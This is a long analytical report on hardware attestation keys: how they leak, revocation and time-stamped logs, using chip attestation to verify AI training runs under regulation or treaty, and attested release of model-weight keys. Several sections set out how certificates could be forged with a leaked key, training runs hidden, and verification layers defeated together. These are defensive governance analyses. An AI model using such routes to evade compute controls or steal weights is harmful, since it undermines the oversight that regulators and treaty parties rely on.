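For AI chips, *N* would usually be 1, but *c* could be large, since a company might have to shut down an expensive server that could no longer prove what it was running. The manufacturer would also be revoking its own customer's key, which is one reason a treaty would have to settle who can revoke keys. If a flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips, *N* would be large again, and the regulator would face the same choice as Google does with a batch key.

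### Intel's revocation in November 2025

Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. They had told Intel about the attack in April, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. As a demonstration, they built a program that automatically signed false reports with a genuine Intel key.

Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. It asked verifiers to use a copy from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the attack became public. A verifier with the new list should now reject the demonstration's reports. But Intel warned that the researchers' sample verification tool, which came with a stored list, would still accept them.

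Any other verifier with an old list had the same problem. One that had downloaded its list just before the update and kept it for the usual 30 days could have accepted the false reports until 9 December, 42 days after publication.

Under the rule above, this should have been an easy decision. The key presumably came from the researchers' own server, so revoking it would not have hurt any honest user. The 12 days therefore probably had more to do with the time Intel needed to identify the key and update its lists than with any doubt about whether to act. (Intel had known about the method since April, but it may not have known which key the researchers had.)

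The revocation also covered only one key. Microcode can't fix the weakness, so every other server of the affected types remained vulnerable to the same attack. Intel would have to discover and revoke any other stolen keys one by one.

Intel could revoke this key because the researchers had publicly shown false reports signed with it. Each report included the key's certificate, so a single report was enough to identify the key. A company that extracted a key for its own use would show its forgeries only to the verifier it wanted to deceive, and that verifier would have no reason to send them to Intel.

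Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it. But an attestation report forged with such a key passes every check, so the suspicion has to come from other evidence. A verifier might see the same key in two places, receive more attestation reports than one machine could produce, or learn from an inspection that a server was doing something other than what was reported.

The chance of such a discovery depends heavily on how often the key is used. Suppose each forged report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising suspicion. If a seller's customers forge 5,000 reports with one key, the chance that nobody notices is 0.999^5000, or less than 1%. That chance rises to 99.5% if a company forges only five. Revocation is therefore much more likely to stop a trade in leaked keys than to stop a single company that forges a few reports.

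A thief can also extract a key long before using it. In a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod pointed out that someone could have extracted a processor's key months or years before a customer installed the processor, for example if it was second-hand. Elod asked whether issuing new keys, inspecting the machine and then locking it away would restore trust. The thread has no replies.

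The plan seems sound if the new keys come after the inspection and the locks hold, but the old key would also have to stop working. According to Intel's 2020 specification, its certificates for these keys last about seven years. An old certificate would presumably remain valid until it expired or Intel revoked it, so a regulator's register should accept only the machine's new key.

### AMD keys that outlived the fix

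Intel can at least issue a server with a new key, but on the first AMD processors with protected virtual machines, the endorsement key was permanent. This is the chip's own key in AMD's certificate chain, and a cloud customer uses it to confirm that a server is genuine. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) extracted the endorsement keys of three of these processors by using flaws in the firmware of the chip's security processor. AMD released updates that fixed the flaws.

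The updates did not restore trust in the processors. Nothing prevented a dishonest cloud provider from reinstalling the older, vulnerable firmware and extracting the key. The key was also derived only from a secret burned into the chip, so updating the firmware did not change it, and a key extracted before the update was still valid afterward. Customers therefore had no way to verify which firmware a server was running.

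A stolen key also endangered customers whose virtual machines ran on servers nobody had attacked. Cloud providers routinely move virtual machines between servers. Before a move, the original server checks that AMD has certified the destination, then sends it the keys that protect the virtual machine's data. A provider with one stolen endorsement key could pose as a certified destination and receive those keys.

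AMD confirmed to the researchers that it could make the processors reject all existing firmware by retiring the root key used to verify it. But customers could not have verified that a particular processor had received this change, and keys that attackers had already extracted would still have worked.

AMD could revoke the certificates of individual processors, so Buhren and colleagues gave it the three keys they had extracted. A cloud provider that extracted a key to spy on its customers would not have handed it over. To be sure of stopping every such provider, AMD would have had to revoke the whole product line, and it couldn't have given the honest owners replacement keys. The researchers concluded that no purely software-based fix was possible.

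A proposed design derives the key from the firmware version *v* as well as the secret, so that *k* = D(*s*, *v*). If version 7 had a flaw, AMD's server could stop issuing certificates for version 7 keys. A customer would then ask for the certificate for version 8, and a key stolen from version 7 would not match it.

AMD's next technology, SEV-SNP, ties keys to versions in a similar way, using repeated hashing (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). Version numbers run from 0 to 255, and the chip hashes its root secret more times for older versions, for example, 247 times for version 8 and 248 for version 7. One more hash turns the version 8 value into the version 7 value, but, as with Intel's keys, nobody can compute the version 8 value from the version 7 value.

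This protects newer keys only while the root secret is safe. In 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from the first generation of SEV-SNP processors using only software, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. They had told AMD about the first part of the attack on 6 January, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May, so verifiers had no public warning for 126 days. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that AMD has patched the flaw the researchers used to get in. But a patch can't change a secret burned into the chip, so a processor whose root secret has leaked can't become trustworthy again.

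| Leaked secret | Can the device get a new one? | Who loses attestation after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Android factory key | Usually not | Every phone that shares the key |
| Intel server key | Yes, but the same attack would work again | One server, until it has a new key |
| AMD endorsement key, first generation | No | One server, permanently |
| AMD root secret, first SEV-SNP generation | No | One server, permanently |

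Before relying on a chip, a regulator should therefore ask whether the manufacturer can replace the chip's deepest secret. If it can't, the regulator should expect to lose some chips permanently, and the company running the chips needs enough spare machines to replace them.

### Reports signed before the revocation

A regulator that learns of a leaked key may already have accepted many reports signed with it. Two recent designs treat such reports in opposite ways. In *Aegon* (2026), AI agents on Android phones sign receipts for the web content they use. If Google revokes a phone's key, new receipts fail verification, but receipts already verified remain valid because "revocation is not retroactive". In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different paper from *Attestable Audits*, a saved certificate shows that an audit program checked a piece of private software. If the manufacturer revokes the platform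 version that produced the certificate, the certificate fails and somebody has to run the audit again.

*Aegon*'s rule is convenient but too lenient, because a thief may have used the key for months before Google revoked it. The rule in *Attestable Audit* is safer, but it can also discard genuine results produced before anyone attacked the platform.

A better rule would depend on when the key leaked. Lundberg (2019) argued for this in a discussion of WebAuthn, a standard for logging in to websites with devices such as security keys. Another participant had worried that one leaked attestation key could force ten million devices out of use. Lundberg replied that only attestation statements made after the leak lose their value, so users could keep the login credentials they had already created.

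For a login, the website has its own record of when the user registered the device. With an attestation report, the date can be harder to establish. A signature doesn't show when somebody made it, so a thief who steals a key in June can sign a report that claims to be from March. Suppose that somebody steals Larch-7's key on 1 June and the theft comes to light in September:

| Report's claimed date | Evidence for the date | Still credible? |
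|---|---|---|
| 10 March | A public log has included it since 10 March | Yes |
| 10 March | None | No, the thief could have made it after 1 June |
| 15 July | A public log has included it since 15 July | No, the thief already had the key |

The regulator may have its own evidence. If it chose the random number 48213 on 10 March and received the signed report that day, it knows the report existed by then. But a court or a rival government would have to take the regulator's word for it.

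A time-stamped public log solves this problem. The regulator sends the log a hash of the report, and the log adds it to a list whose entries nobody can change or remove undetected. Years later, anyone who has the report can compute its hash and see when the log received it. The log receives only the hash, so the company's information stays private.

The log shows only that the report existed by a certain date. The regulator also needs to know when the key leaked. As Lundberg noted, much depends on how long the breach went undiscovered. If a factory can show that intruders copied its files on 1 June, reports logged before then are safe. If the regulator knows only that the theft was discovered in September, every report since the key was created is in doubt unless other evidence supports it.

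A company that extracts its own server's key is the worst case, since it may have done so on the day the server arrived. It could forge a report and log it immediately, so the log would show the correct date even though the report was false. Public logs therefore help against someone who steals the key later, but not against a company that cheated from the start.

In *Designing SGX Applications for Recoverability*, Crews calls the two kinds of protection recoverability and bounded lookback. A system has recoverability if repairs at some point stop an earlier attacker from keeping control. It has bounded lookback if steps taken at some point protect everything before that point from a later attacker. Replacing a key provides recoverability, and logging a report provides bounded lookback. Crews found that bounded lookback is hard to achieve for confidential data. For example, once somebody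 had extracted Secret Network's master key, no log entry could have protected its old transactions.

Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key. With Remote Key Provisioning, a stolen attestation key stops working within 14 days, even if nobody notices the theft. If the device also erases each old key, the thief can't sign anything with earlier keys, so at most 14 days of reports are in doubt, compared with about seven years for a key with one of Intel's certificates. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents, also limits the harm from a stolen signing key, using expiry dates, a revocation list and regular key replacement.

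Short-lived certificates and logs work best together. When someone examines a report years later, its certificate will have expired, but the log entry shows that the report existed while the certificate was valid. Neither measure helps much if the thief has the permanent secret that the device uses to derive its keys or request new certificates. A thief with the root secret of one of the AMD processors that Shen and Qin attacked could compute the key for every firmware version, old or new.

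A company might also leave unfavourable reports out of the log. Numbering the reports makes gaps visible, provided the company can't reset the counter. *AMORT-V1* tested this by restoring old copies of a device's records, which could have made the device reuse numbers. A version with a counter in a separate security chip detected all 150 attempts. Restarting took about 10 milliseconds with this protection and 6 without it.

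If the date of the leak is unknown, the regulator may have to repeat the work on a machine it trusts, as *Attestable Audit* suggests. This takes fairly little effort if the program compiles to the same file each time, because the new measurement matches the old one and only the certificate needs replacing. If the new file differs, the company also has to install it.

Safety tests of an AI model can also be repeated if somebody has kept the weights, the test data and the audit code. Repeating a large training run, however, could occupy thousands of chips for months, and small differences in the order of calculations could produce different weights, so the new hash might not match the old one even if the company had been honest. The original reports may therefore be the only practical evidence about training, and a key that leaked at an unknown date could leave the regulator unable to rely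 on them.

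## Verifying training runs under regulation or treaty

Proposals for AI oversight would rely heavily on training records, even though these records are hard to replace. Chips would attest to the code and data that produced a model, and to the amount of computation used to train it. Some proposals also include chips that stop working when their owner breaks the rules. A leaked key would do different damage in each case, and a company could hide a training run without one.

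### From saved snapshots to workload certificates

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed firmware that would save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, hash them, and store the hashes or send them to a server the verifier trusts. According to Ansari, inspectors would then analyse the logs from a sample of chips. They would use a neutral computer cluster that both sides trusted, because cryptographic proofs needed too much computation. Shavit left the design of a provably secure protocol to later work.

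In 2024, the Center for a New American Security estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. A RAND report from the same year described "offline licensing", under which a GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. It also warned that the security features in existing AI chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

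In July 2025, Baker and colleagues outlined how workload certificates might work in practice. They limited their scheme to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. It would go roughly like this:

1. The chip starts up only with system software that an agreed authority has approved.
2. The company loads a job and declares whether it is training a model or running a finished one. It also declares where the weights and data will be in memory.
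3. The system software checks this declaration against the code and the data that the chip handles.
4. The software, or a later check on a trusted machine, tests whether the job follows the rules, for example whether the training data includes prohibited biological sequences.
5. The chip signs the result.

For a run with code *c*, data *d*, finished weights *w* and *q* arithmetic operations, the certificate would be *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*c*), H(*d*), H(*w*), *q*), where *sk* is the signing key and H is the hash function. Anyone who has *sk* can choose all four values.

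Checking the declaration is still an unsolved problem, because a company could disguise its weights or data as something else. A record of the software a machine ran is easier to produce. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab that uses keys in existing processors and GPUs. These keys sign a record of the software the machine starts with, along with a temporary key that signs whatever the company loads later. An auditor with the full logs can then check what the machine ran.

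### What one leaked key would allow

A valid report is convincing only if the manufacturer issued the key properly, the key stayed secret, it belongs to the right machine, and nobody has failed to revoke it after a leak. The three uses depend on these assumptions to different degrees:

| Use | Assumptions it needs | What one leaked attestation key allows |
|---|---|---|
| Showing which code and data produced a model | Proper issue, secrecy and revocation | A false certificate for a declared run |
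| Reporting how much computation a run used | All four, especially the link to a machine | A false count for one chip, or for a whole cluster if one chip signs for the rest |
| Stopping chips that lack a licence | All four, and a secret licensing key | False usage reports that win a new licence, so that an undeclared run can continue |

Suppose a company trains a model on prohibited data and then signs a certificate that lists the hash of a permitted dataset. If the verifier accepts a signature from any genuine chip, the company needs only one chip's attestation key and one false certificate. It matters less which machine did the training, since the rule applies to the model.

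Which machine a leaked key came from matters more when the verifier is adding up computation. If 10,000 chips each sign their own count, one leaked key lets someone falsify about 0.01% of the total. But if a lead processor signs one certificate for the whole cluster, its key lets them falsify the entire total. Baker and colleagues suggest that the lead processor could list the chips in the cluster to help a verifier notice missing ones, but this would also make that processor's key the best one to steal.

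A company might be able to falsify the count without obtaining a key, by changing the counter so that the chip signs the wrong number with its genuine key. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement, because firmware can access them and Nvidia built them for debugging.

Licensing partly reverses the roles, because the chip checks a signature from the licensing authority. The authority's signing key is therefore the most valuable secret, and anyone who stole it could license every chip that trusts the authority. In one published design, the manufacturer writes the authority's public key into the chip's permanent memory. Such a chip presumably couldn't switch to a new key after a leak, which would leave the authority in the same position as AMD with its first endorsement keys.

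### Runs that leave no certificate

A company that wants to hide a run completely has no reason to forge a certificate for it. It could run the job without the certificate software, delete the certificate afterwards, or use chips the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier would then receive only genuine certificates, signed with keys that had never leaked. A signature is evidence that a statement is authentic, but it can't show that no others exist. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that records based on existing enclaves have this limit, because developers can use different software.

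For known chips, Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies. A chip could keep a permanent count of its certificates, so that a deleted one leaves a gap. It could also lose its licence unless its owner sends in certificates regularly. Or the verifier could account for the chips' time. If *N* chips were available for *T* hours, and certificate *i* covers *h*ᵢ chip-hours, the unexplained time is

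*U* = *N* × *T* − Σ*h*ᵢ.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips available for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and its certificates cover 90% of that time. The company blames repairs and idle periods for the rest. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, the uncertified 10% is enough for 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

That would be a serious violation under some proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. To rule out a run of that size in this cluster, the verifier would have to account for about 97% of the chips' time.

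The formula also depends on the verifier knowing *N*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that hidden chips are the part of an agreement most likely to become unmanageable. The research institute Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

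According to a single analysis, satellites can reliably find an unconcealed data centre that holds 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

How much this matters depends on the limit. A run of *Q* operations on *N* chips that each perform *r* operations a second takes *t* = *Q* / (*N* × *r*). With the same value of *r* as before, a hidden cluster would reach the limits in various proposals after these times:

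| Limit on training | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A limit of 10²⁷ operations is fairly easy to enforce, because a violator would need a huge site for most of a year. Under the draft treaty's lower limit, a violator could exceed it in a month with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so negotiators would be under pressure to lower the limit over time. This would make hidden sites harder to find.

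### Phone owners, cloud operators and states

The public record of leaked keys comes mostly from phones and commercial servers. A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have more resources, and more reason to use them, than anyone in that record.

| | Phone owner | Cloud operator | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Their own phones | All of its servers | Every chip on its territory, and perhaps the factories |
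| Budget | Small | Far more than known attacks on servers cost | Specialised chip laboratories |
| Time | Often days or weeks before Google revokes a traded key | The working life of a server | Years, including the years before a treaty |
| Motive | Using a banking app, or fraud | Usually weak, because customers would leave | An advantage over a rival |

A cloud operator's motive changes if it also trains its own models, because it then gains from a false report about itself.

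Ansari expects commercial cheats to attack mainly software, for example by exploiting weak firmware checks. Well-funded non-state groups could attempt some physical attacks. States could examine and alter individual circuits, but Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips would cost too much, and worries more about a backdoor in a whole production run. Ansari thinks the goal should be chips that show evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than chips that resist every attack.

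TEE.fail weakens the cost part of Ansari's argument, because it was a physical attack that an ordinary company could afford. At 15 minutes per server, the slower of two published estimates, one set of equipment could attack 1,250 servers, enough for 10,000 GPUs, in about 13 days. The argument is stronger for the GPUs themselves, whose keys are probably harder to extract.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that records signed by existing hardware might be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. The TEE.fail attack, made public six months later, needed no major effort. A domestic regulator can still search offices, protect whistleblowers and prosecute executives, so a company risks more by forging a certificate than a state would under a treaty. But then the law is the deterrent, and the certificate is mainly useful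 as a false statement that prosecutors can use as evidence.

### When one side's companies hold the root key

Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the chips that train large models. It also holds the root key for their certificates and runs the service that verifiers use to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Under a treaty between the United States and China, a company from one side would therefore control these chips' design, root key and certificate revocation, though the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors.

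Suppose China is checking an American cluster. Nvidia could certify chips that don't exist, or sign firmware that produces false certificates, and the certificate chains would still be valid. Keeping every chip's key secret would not protect China from this.

If the United States were checking a Chinese cluster of Nvidia chips, China would have the chips and could try to extract their keys. But China would also have to worry that the US government might press Nvidia to revoke the keys of chips that had not been tampered with, making China look like a violator. If the chips needed licences to run, the United States might also be able to switch them off. If the chips were Chinese-designed, the United States would instead have to worry about China's influence over the designer.

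Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the manufacturer's key so that the verifier, rather than the manufacturer, has the power to approve system software. The two sides could also start up an approved system together and record the measurements it produces, so that neither has to rely on the designer's figures. To check the hardware, inspectors could pick chips at random, strip them layer by layer under a microscope, and compare them with the disclosed design.

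Checking how chips are designed and manufactured would require chip designers to reveal closely guarded secrets, and it might still not be enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique for these checks gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary.

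Petrie and Aarne propose dividing trust among three small processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same checks and decide by majority. If each has an independent 5% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. This improvement depends on the manufacturers being independent, so no two should answer to the same government.

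Control over revocation is harder to share. If either party can revoke a key alone, it can put its rival's compliant chips out of use. If both have to agree, a cheating party can protect its own leaked key by refusing. A treaty could let either side suspend a key for a short time but require a joint vote or a neutral member for permanent revocation. During a suspension, the parties could apply the draft treaty's rule that when verification can't give enough assurance, the owner must power the chips off, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms confirm that they stay off.

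Baker and colleagues propose a licensing compromise that China or any other chip importer might find easier to accept. The prover would issue licences to its own chips from a few machines that the verifier monitors. The verifier would see every licence but could not refuse any.

### Redesigned chips as the main evidence

Supporters of attestation can argue that these are problems with today's hardware and the current owners of the root keys. A chip handles the actual code and data of a training run, while a power meter provides only indirect evidence of what the run might be. Baker and colleagues therefore expect checks inside chips to eventually leave the smallest margin of error. These checks could also run continuously in thousands of servers and give the verifier a simple pass or fail without revealing trade secrets.

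The most developed plan of this kind is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Petrie and Aarne describe a small "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip, with both inside an enclosure that protects them from tampering. In one version, the processor replaces the card that connects the chip to the network, so data passing between servers must go through it. Ammann, in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, describes such a processor that could block computations under rules agreed on by several governments. Specified parties would have to approve any changes to the rules.

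*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends an open-source design for the guarantee processor and suggests developing early protocols on the attestation features that GPUs and processors already have. This would let engineers test the protocols soon, though a prover could still attack the existing hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses non-technical conditions that states would need before trusting the devices.

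Intel gave up replay protection to support more memory. A separate processor could avoid that compromise because it has a narrower job, so its designers would have less reason to trade security for speed or memory.

The enclosure is harder to get right. For records of past work, it only has to show visible evidence of tampering. For promises about future work, it has to disable the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the US standard for physically protected cryptographic hardware, and researchers had broken an older IBM product of the same type. AI chips also produce much more heat than these devices, and the enclosure has to let it out.

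Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in guarantees would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If the manufacturer started in January 2027, this would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted devices could arrive sooner but might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for hardware governance on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Several bear directly on training runs:

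| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Attestation with commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with the chips in its possession | Needs research and development |
| Operation counters built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Proof of how a company trained a model | Needs research and development |
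| Off-switches in chips | Needs research and development |
| Several governments jointly approving each run | Speculative |

Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least ready. Nobody had yet built the full guarantee-processor design and tested it against physical attacks. Governments may also have limited time to require new chip features, because they can do so only while a few companies make the advanced chips. Ansari thinks this leverage could weaken by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view.

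These ratings are one author's reading of the literature, and at least one relies on outdated information. Ansari rates workload attestation lower partly because it could not cover several GPUs, but Nvidia has since raised the limit to eight per virtual machine. On-site inspection is the main exception to the general finding, since it suits a treaty well and is already possible. This favours schemes that don't require new chips.

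### Verification without the prover's chips

If a company can extract a key from any server it owns, a cautious verifier might disregard everything the company's chips sign. Cankaya and colleagues show how much the verifier could still learn from the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world.

The proposed device hashes all the data that enters or leaves. The verifier receives only the hashes and can later ask for the data behind any of them. The company sends that data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and compares the results. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

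The two sides never have to trust the same processor in the device, so there is no attestation key for the company to steal and no root key for the parties to argue over. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the company a copy of the light, which lets it check that the verifier receives only hashes. The device also needs random numbers that neither side can control, so each side commits to a secret number, *a* or *b*, before either reveals one, and the device combines them as *r* = *a* ⊕ *b*. As long as one side chose its number at random, the other can't control the result.

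The design is untested, and it works only if no other connection leaves the building. It wouldn't directly stop a secret training run, but it is meant to stop the company from getting the results out. Some information could still leave inside ordinary AI output. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, 200,000 GPUs at full use could leak enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect this leak to shrink as methods for repeating AI computations exactly improve.

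Switching chips off is simpler. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable even when all other monitoring leaves doubts, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a monitored facility from a single point. This is a good argument for a treaty that bans large training runs, but it is less useful for one that permits them under conditions, because the verifier would then need to know what the chips are doing. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

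### Six layers and what could defeat them together

Baker and colleagues take a middle position. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect any violation:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of code and data | The company holds the chips, and the verifier may not trust their designer |
| Network taps inside the cluster | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
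| Physical sensors and re-run samples | Power use, and whether declared work gives the declared result | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Disclosures by staff | Depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

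Baker and colleagues tested their proposals in interviews with 18 experts. They think the three technical layers will probably remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress, while the three that rely on people could start with little preparation.

This arrangement remains largely effective if an attestation key leaks. If the company forges a certificate to hide prohibited training data, the verifier can take one saved copy of the weights, repeat a short segment of the declared training, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy. The forged certificate doesn't change which weights the declared data produces. A company might construct a false series of copies, so Baker and colleagues want further tests for that. Network taps and power sensors don't use the chip's key either.

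Other failures would affect several layers at once. Taps can read the traffic between chips only if it is unencrypted or the company shares the keys, but the protected mode that supports attestation may encrypt it. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving that mode off during normal work and using it only for occasional tests, which would produce fewer signed records. If the verifier re-runs samples on the same model of chip, a backdoor added by the chip's designer can affect both the original work and the re-run.

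Hidden sites are the most serious weakness shared by the three technical layers. Inspectors can't attach a tap or a sensor to a cluster they haven't found. Baker and colleagues include measures for dealing with hidden clusters, including tracking chips from the factory and building chips that need a licence. But chips sold before the treaty have no licence requirement built in and may lack a complete ownership record, so all three layers would depend on the same search for old hardware.

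The layers that rely on people also share a weakness. A government could weaken whistleblowing, interviews and foreign intelligence all at once by choosing a small, loyal team, keeping it under surveillance and coaching it for interviews.

Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If there is also a 10% chance that a hidden site defeats all the technical layers, and an independent 10% chance that a loyal team defeats all the others, the chance of missing the violation rises to about 1.5%. If instead there is a 10% chance that a single secret project has both the hidden site and the loyal team, the chance of missing the violation is about 10%, however many layers the treaty has.

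Large projects are difficult to keep secret because anyone involved might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Attacking the chips could require extra staff. However, the cheap attacks on server processors would need only a few people. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the engineering work, which would also leave fewer potential whistleblowers in the training project.

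## Protecting model weights and proving what is deployed

After training a model, a company runs its weights on many servers, some of which may belong to a cloud provider. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Attestation could help the company keep the weights secret on machines it doesn't control, and help users and auditors confirm which model is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, covers design principles and security risks for such systems. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, describes the aims as protecting the weights and keeping users' data private.

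### Releasing a key to an attested machine

Under attested key release, the owner stores the weights in encrypted form and gives the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report passes. Suppose an AI company rents a server called Alder-3 from a cloud provider. The company is now the verifier and the provider is the prover:

1. The company encrypts the weights with a key *K* and copies the encrypted file to the provider's storage.
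2. The protected program on Alder-3 generates a new key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory.
3. The hardware signs a report with the program's measurement, the company's random number and a hash of the new public key.
4. The company's key service checks the report, as the regulator did for Larch-7.
5. If the report passes, the service encrypts *K* with the program's public key and sends it.
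6. The program recovers *K* and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The provider can copy everything that crosses its network without learning *K*. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the encrypted model as "inert" until it reaches an attested machine. It also argues, citing Anthropic, that attestation has to be mutual. The user would check the machine before sending a prompt, and the model's owner would check it before sending the key.

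The attestation report has to cover the AI program as well as the virtual machine around it. Many cloud customers manage their software with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a running confidential virtual machine and read its data. The virtual machine's attestation report would still be valid. Their system therefore releases keys only to a measured AI program and disables the functions an administrator could use to copy its memory. The key service runs in its own enclave, so users can attest it before they trust it. However, one successful attack on that enclave could expose the keys to many models, which makes it an attractive target.

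### Why revocation cannot recall the weights

A thief with a leaked attestation key can forge the report in step 3 and put their own public key in it. The key service then sends *K* to the thief.

A bank stops losing money to a leaked key once it rejects that key, so rejecting it sooner reduces the harm. With weights, most of the harm comes from the first forgery the service accepts. Suppose the service releases *K* to a thief at 10:00 and the manufacturer revokes the attestation key at noon, far faster than the 12 days Intel took after TEE.fail. The service will refuse the thief's next request, but the thief still has *K*. The company can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but that doesn't affect a copy the thief has already decrypted.

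The model's size offers some protection, because copying a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours, and somebody might notice the traffic. But the decryption key *K* can be as short as 32 bytes, and a thief needs only *K* if they already have the encrypted file, perhaps from storage that the company guarded lightly because the file was encrypted. The company should therefore guard the encrypted file almost as carefully as the original.

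A thief may not need a forged attestation report to steal model weights. On AMD's newest servers, researchers read secrets from a confidential virtual machine whose attestation key was still safe. A dishonest provider could therefore let Alder-3 pass every check with genuine reports and take the weights afterwards.

### Secret Network's master key

This has already happened to Secret Network, the blockchain whose machines all held the same master key in their enclaves. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted that key in 2022, and the network replaced it.

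In 2025, Chuang and colleagues obtained Secret Network's master key in a different way, by reading a private key from the enclave of a single node. They had already extracted an Intel signing key and could have forged a report to join the network, but they didn't need a false report for this attack, so a revocation list would not have stopped them. They cite Secret Network's documentation as an example of the claim that such attacks need a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.

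Every server that runs a model needs to decrypt its weights, so an attacker who reads the protected memory of one server holding the full weights can steal the whole model. Suppose 5,000 servers each hold the full weights, and each has an independent 0.01% chance per year that somebody reads its protected memory. The chance that the weights are stolen within a year is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39%. If the servers share users' requests equally, the same attack on one server would expose only about 0.02% of the prompts. Spreading work over more servers therefore reduces the share of prompts exposed by any one attack, but makes the weights more likely to be stolen.

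The comparison with Secret Network is too pessimistic in one respect. Anyone with a suitable machine could join that network, so an attacker could work undisturbed at home, but a model's owner can choose which data centres to use and release *K* only to listed processors inside them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes data centre security as the only obstacle between the TEE.fail equipment and the attestation keys. That security does less to stop the provider's staff, or a government that can give them orders. Servers in one building also share guards and technicians, so their risks aren't independent, and the 39% is only an illustration.

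The comparison is too optimistic in another respect, because Secret Network could protect later transactions with a new master key, but an AI company can't make stolen weights useless by changing a key. It would have to train a better model and wait for the old one to lose its value. If a model needs several servers, the company could reduce the risk by giving each server the key to only its own part of the weights. A thief would then have to read the memory of every server to get all the weights.

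### WhatsApp's checks beyond AMD's signature

The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that when weights are decrypted only inside the protected system, stealing them requires breaking the same protections that keep prompts private. A company that relies on enclaves to protect its weights therefore has a commercial reason to fix flaws that would also expose its users' prompts. The essay gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

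WhatsApp already has one. Meta can't read ordinary WhatsApp messages, because only the users' devices have the keys. Its Private Processing service lets users ask an AI model on Meta's servers to summarize unread messages, for example, without making the messages available to Meta. The user's phone is the verifier. The servers use AMD's confidential virtual machines and Nvidia H100 GPUs.

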